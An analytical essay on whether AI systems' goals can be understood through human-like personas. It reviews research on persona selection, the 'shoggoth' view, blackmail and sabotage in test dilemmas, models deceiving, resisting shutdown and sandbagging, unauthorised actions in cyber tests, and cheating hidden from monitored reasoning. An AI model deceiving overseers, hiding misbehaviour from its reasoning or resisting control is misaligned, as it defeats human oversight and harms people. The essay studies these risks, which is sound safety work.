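In these cases, an everyday judgement about people helps to explain what a network will do in situations far from its training, and we want the same help from an intelligible goal. But several of the results surprised the researchers, and the explanation came later, so it may look more obvious than it was, like the explanations of ice cream. For example, few people who knew only about the birds would have predicted the 38 states.

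### A secret goal of making paperclips

Models also talk about themselves as if they were people, though developers had no obvious reason to train them to do this. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and reasoned less well when it did.

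I don't think such remarks are much evidence about goals. They are good evidence that a network draws on human text when it writes the Assistant's lines, but a system that merely continued text and had no goals might also write "our ancestors".

Marks and colleagues describe a more relevant case. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", wrote a reminder not to mention paperclips, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

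Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. They think it more likely that the network had learned that the Assistant is an AI, and so produced the sort of secret goal that AIs have in stories. People have written so much about Bostrom's paperclip maximiser that it has become a stock character, which a language model can imitate.

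The goal Claude named was easy to understand, but Claude did not actually want paperclips. The opening words already presupposed that the model had a secret goal, so it only had to supply one. The case supports the theory that models take their characters from text, and it is a good reason not to rely on what a model says it wants.

Evidence from inside a network is harder to dismiss than what the model says. Researchers trained GPT-4o on narrow bad behaviour, and it became broadly malicious. They found that an internal feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had become more active. They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this feature. It was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

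In another study, researchers found a direction in several networks' internal states that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. Characters who are helpful human professionals lie close to the Assistant along this direction. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state away from the Assistant, the model seemed to stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. They found the same direction in the networks before post-training, which suggests that post-training selected a kind of character that was already there.

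In these studies, as in the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, researchers changed something inside a network and observed what it did next. The findings are still open to doubt. Marks and colleagues point out that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones a network acquires later. If so, researchers would mostly find the familiar features from pre-training. Méloux and colleagues recall a related mistake in neuroscience, where researchers inferred what a person was thinking from which brain region was active, although one region can serve several functions. A feature that responds to villains in novels might likewise serve a different function when the model writes code.

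### Who is behind the character?

Even if people understood the Assistant completely, they might not know all the goals of the system, because the network that plays the Assistant could have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does and describe a range of possible answers.

The "masked shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is at one extreme. On this view, the network is an agent that wears the Assistant as a mask only because doing so serves its own purposes. An actor playing Hamlet could similarly have the prince argue for higher pay for actors. Unlike the actor's motive, the shoggoth's might be impossible for us to understand. In a sufficiently unusual situation, the shoggoth might stop playing the Assistant and openly pursue its own goals.

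At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. The Assistant may want things, but the network has no goals of its own for the Assistant to serve.

Other possibilities fall in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The network might learn to detect when a user is getting bored and switch to a different persona. None of the personas would have the goal of keeping the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal. Marks and colleagues call the part that does the switching a router. The network might also follow the plot of a story. An assistant that was helpful at first could later become corrupt without having planned to, like the main character of the television series *Breaking Bad*.

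| View | What has goals? | Is it enough to know the Assistant's goals? | Could people state the other goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The network itself | No | Perhaps not |
| Router | The personas, and in a limited sense the mechanism that switches between them | Not always | Probably, from what training rewarded |
| Story | The personas, within a plot that may have its own direction | Not always | Probably, since the plots come from human text |
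| Operating system | Only the personas | Yes | There are none |

A router that switches a network between personas could make the system deceptive even if none of the personas lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. An auditor who searched the network for signs of lying could miss the switch to Bob, even though users would get the same false impression in both cases.

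Marks and colleagues don't think the available experiments settle whether there is a shoggoth, meaning a network with goals of its own behind the Assistant. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote more of the file. This is some evidence against a shoggoth, because the network showed no goals of its own without the Assistant. The evidence is weak, though, because an agent with secret goals would have little reason to reveal them in a computer file.

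In another experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks the model had to do, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, one of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. Tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers tried 50 versions, with different tasks and with the two sides of the coin swapped, and the model generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained network usually gave each side a probability of about a half.

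The Assistant wasn't speaking here, so its preferences had spread beyond its own lines. Perhaps the network itself had acquired them, as the shoggoth view holds. It might instead have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers, or the other characters might have taken on the Assistant's traits. All three explanations involve a preference that people can state. The experiment could hardly have revealed any other kind, because the researchers had to choose two tasks knowing already that the model preferred one to the other.

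### Misbehaviour with familiar motives

If today's AI systems had strange goals of their own, we might expect to see those goals when the systems misbehave. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) examines the record in response to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument from evolution leads them to expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives. AI systems had by then deceived people, resisted being shut down, tried to copy themselves to other computers and deliberately done badly on tests, but mostly for reasons that people could follow. Some were trying to be helpful or avoid causing harm, some were trying to finish a task, and others had slipped into a different but recognisable persona. A few might have come to value power or survival for its own sake. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue for the sake of a strange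 goal, though he warned that this "could change fast".

More serious incidents have happened since, but the reported problems with the models are still common human failings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. However, Anthropic was still investigating when it published this, and "motivated reasoning" describes how a model reached a conclusion, not what its goal was.

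Carlsmith also thinks pessimists often weigh the evidence unfairly. Many of them treated the erratic behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, so they should take some comfort from how few later chatbots have behaved like Sydney.

He is also cautious about the evidence for his own side. Researchers often find human concepts inside networks, but they are more likely to recognise and report concepts they already have. A similar bias may affect which incidents we notice. We recognise blackmail because we know what it is, but we might dismiss a strange system's pursuit of a strange goal as a malfunction.

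Some of the reasoning that models write also casts doubt on the familiar explanations. Carlsmith mentions transcripts from work on AI scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Some passages repeat words such as "illusions" and "marinade" where they have no obvious meaning. Carlsmith finds these passages creepy and says that how to interpret them is an open question. The words might be a private shorthand or just a quirk that training never corrected. He thinks it quite plausible that if we really understood how current systems make decisions, their motives would turn out to be very strange.

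Carlsmith's main argument is that strange motives need not be fatal. An AI running the future according to its own values would need almost exactly the right ones, but an assistant needs only to follow instructions and reject any chance to seize power or escape control. He compares such an assistant to an image classifier. Altered pictures that would never fool a human can fool a classifier, so it clearly doesn't recognize cats the way we do, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI might have an odd concept of resisting shutdown and still never interfere with its off switch in any situation it actually encounters.

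People would then not need to understand most of a system's motives, as long as they could predict its refusals. Carlsmith admits that alien motives make refusals harder to predict, because people have less idea how such motives will apply in a new situation. A system that also had long-term goals might look for a plan that had much the same effect as a forbidden one but that it didn't classify as forbidden. Carlsmith calls relying on alien drives to restrain an AI smarter than humans "extremely dangerous", and he hopes that reliable assistants could help people find something safer.

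### Where human descriptions mislead

Some language model behaviour would be odd in any character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the network playing its character badly. If a character in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better. The network may likewise be trying to play a knowledgeable assistant and failing.

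That is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to test and therefore less useful. If we attribute human-like behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to mistakes in playing it, almost anything a model does will fit the theory.

One such prediction is that if training shapes a character, a model that learns to behave well in one setting should also behave better in others, just as people who are honest at home tend to be honest at work. But Lindsey, one of the three researchers who set out the persona selection model in February 2026, reported in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

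Experiments by other Anthropic researchers help to show when this happens. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model took the harmful option in 22 per cent of cases on average. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training and measured the amount of training text in tokens.

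| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

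Training on examples of good behaviour had little effect until the examples included reasons. The most efficient training used examples in which the AI advised somebody facing a dilemma but faced none itself. This training also gave the best overall result in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test could bring misbehaviour in the test close to zero without improving the model's behaviour in very different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved elsewhere much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

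Lindsey's remark and these results don't conflict. A description such as "won't resort to blackmail" can fit a model perfectly in the cases people have checked and still be wrong about its character. Kutasov and colleagues think the original trouble arose because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chat. They suggest that the model responded to an unfamiliar dilemma as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and did what AIs in such stories do. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. People who knew Claude's character well could therefore have described it correctly and still mispredicted what the system would do.

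A developer's wishes also don't determine what a model learns from an example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical training in good behaviour but adopted different values, because the researchers had first trained them on different descriptions of their character. This fits the persona selection model well, but it means that nobody can work out a model's values from the rewarded behaviour alone.

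It is less clear how long such descriptions keep their influence. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one comparison. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less lasting effect, using documents about badly behaved AIs from an earlier study that Marks and colleagues cite in support of their theory. These documents made the model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Documents about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference in more realistic tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but a developer can't assume that a character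 will last through later training.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its aims. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from Google's released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model's use of words connected with such cheating fell by 61 per cent, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of cheats it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

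If the number of cheats also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write while they reason.

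The model's apparent aim, to get a good score with less work, was still understandable but had become harder to see. Sometimes people can see the behaviour but can't convincingly explain the aim behind it. OpenAI, for example, has reported misbehaviour by its agents that it could not satisfactorily explain.

### From today's systems to a superintelligence

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thought that most current models were "pretty well aligned", and would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average human would want. The essay also explains why evhub remained very worried about future systems. Whether what we know about current models extends to a superintelligence depends on what makes current models understandable and whether a superintelligence would still have it.

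Human text is the most important source of this legibility, because it gives a network human concepts and characters before reinforcement learning begins. But a network can become a capable agent without human text, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning, with no human character to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore have to explain why reinforcement learning in a language model wouldn't also produce an agent independent of the model's personas.

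One reason they give is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the network already has. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Another reason they give is that adapting the personas during training should be easier than building a new agent beside them. Evolution similarly adapted one set of forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

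That comparison can support either side. A bat's wing has the same bones as a human arm, but nobody who had seen only arms would have predicted flight. Reinforcement learning might likewise preserve a network's human concepts but put them to a use that no human character ever had.

Companies did far more post-training in 2025 than before, but Marks and colleagues didn't find that their theory had become worse at predicting what models do. They expect harder tests of it in the future. Almost all the post-training they describe consists of conversations, where a helpful person is a good model of how to behave. Human characters would be less useful models for a system that read raw data from industrial sensors or directly ran machinery in hundreds of factories. A superintelligence would presumably do many things that no person in its training text had done.

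Human-written descriptions of character could also come to influence models less. People wrote Claude's constitution, but language models wrote the stories and documents that Kutasov and colleagues used to teach it. Later models also learn from text about earlier ones. This may help by giving a new model a well-known AI character to copy, but it also means the character comes less directly from people. If long reinforcement learning can undo the effect of such documents, as OpenAI's experiment suggests, a good description at the start will help less.

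A model's thinking may also become harder to read. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Looking inside the network could make up for some of this, since better networks are evidently not always harder to interpret. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

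More reinforcement learning could make a system's goals less human-like without making them unintelligible. Developers choose what to reward and can usually say what it is, such as a passing test, a satisfied user or a profitable business. Marks and colleagues expect that if a simple router acquired a goal, people could probably predict the goal from its training. "Get the highest score" is no harder to understand than "make as many paperclips as possible", and Bostrom's argument would apply to either. But many goals can earn the same reward, as with the coin in CoinRun, and some of them may depend on features of the task that nobody has noticed. There may also be no stable goal behind a system's failures, as the Hot Mess study suggests for some of today's models.

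Developers could watch for such a change by repeating the experiment with insecure code on models trained with more and more reinforcement learning. If judgements about character predicted the results less and less well, that would be an early sign that the Assistant no longer explained what the system did. But a superintelligence might recognise the experiment and know what result the developers hoped to see.
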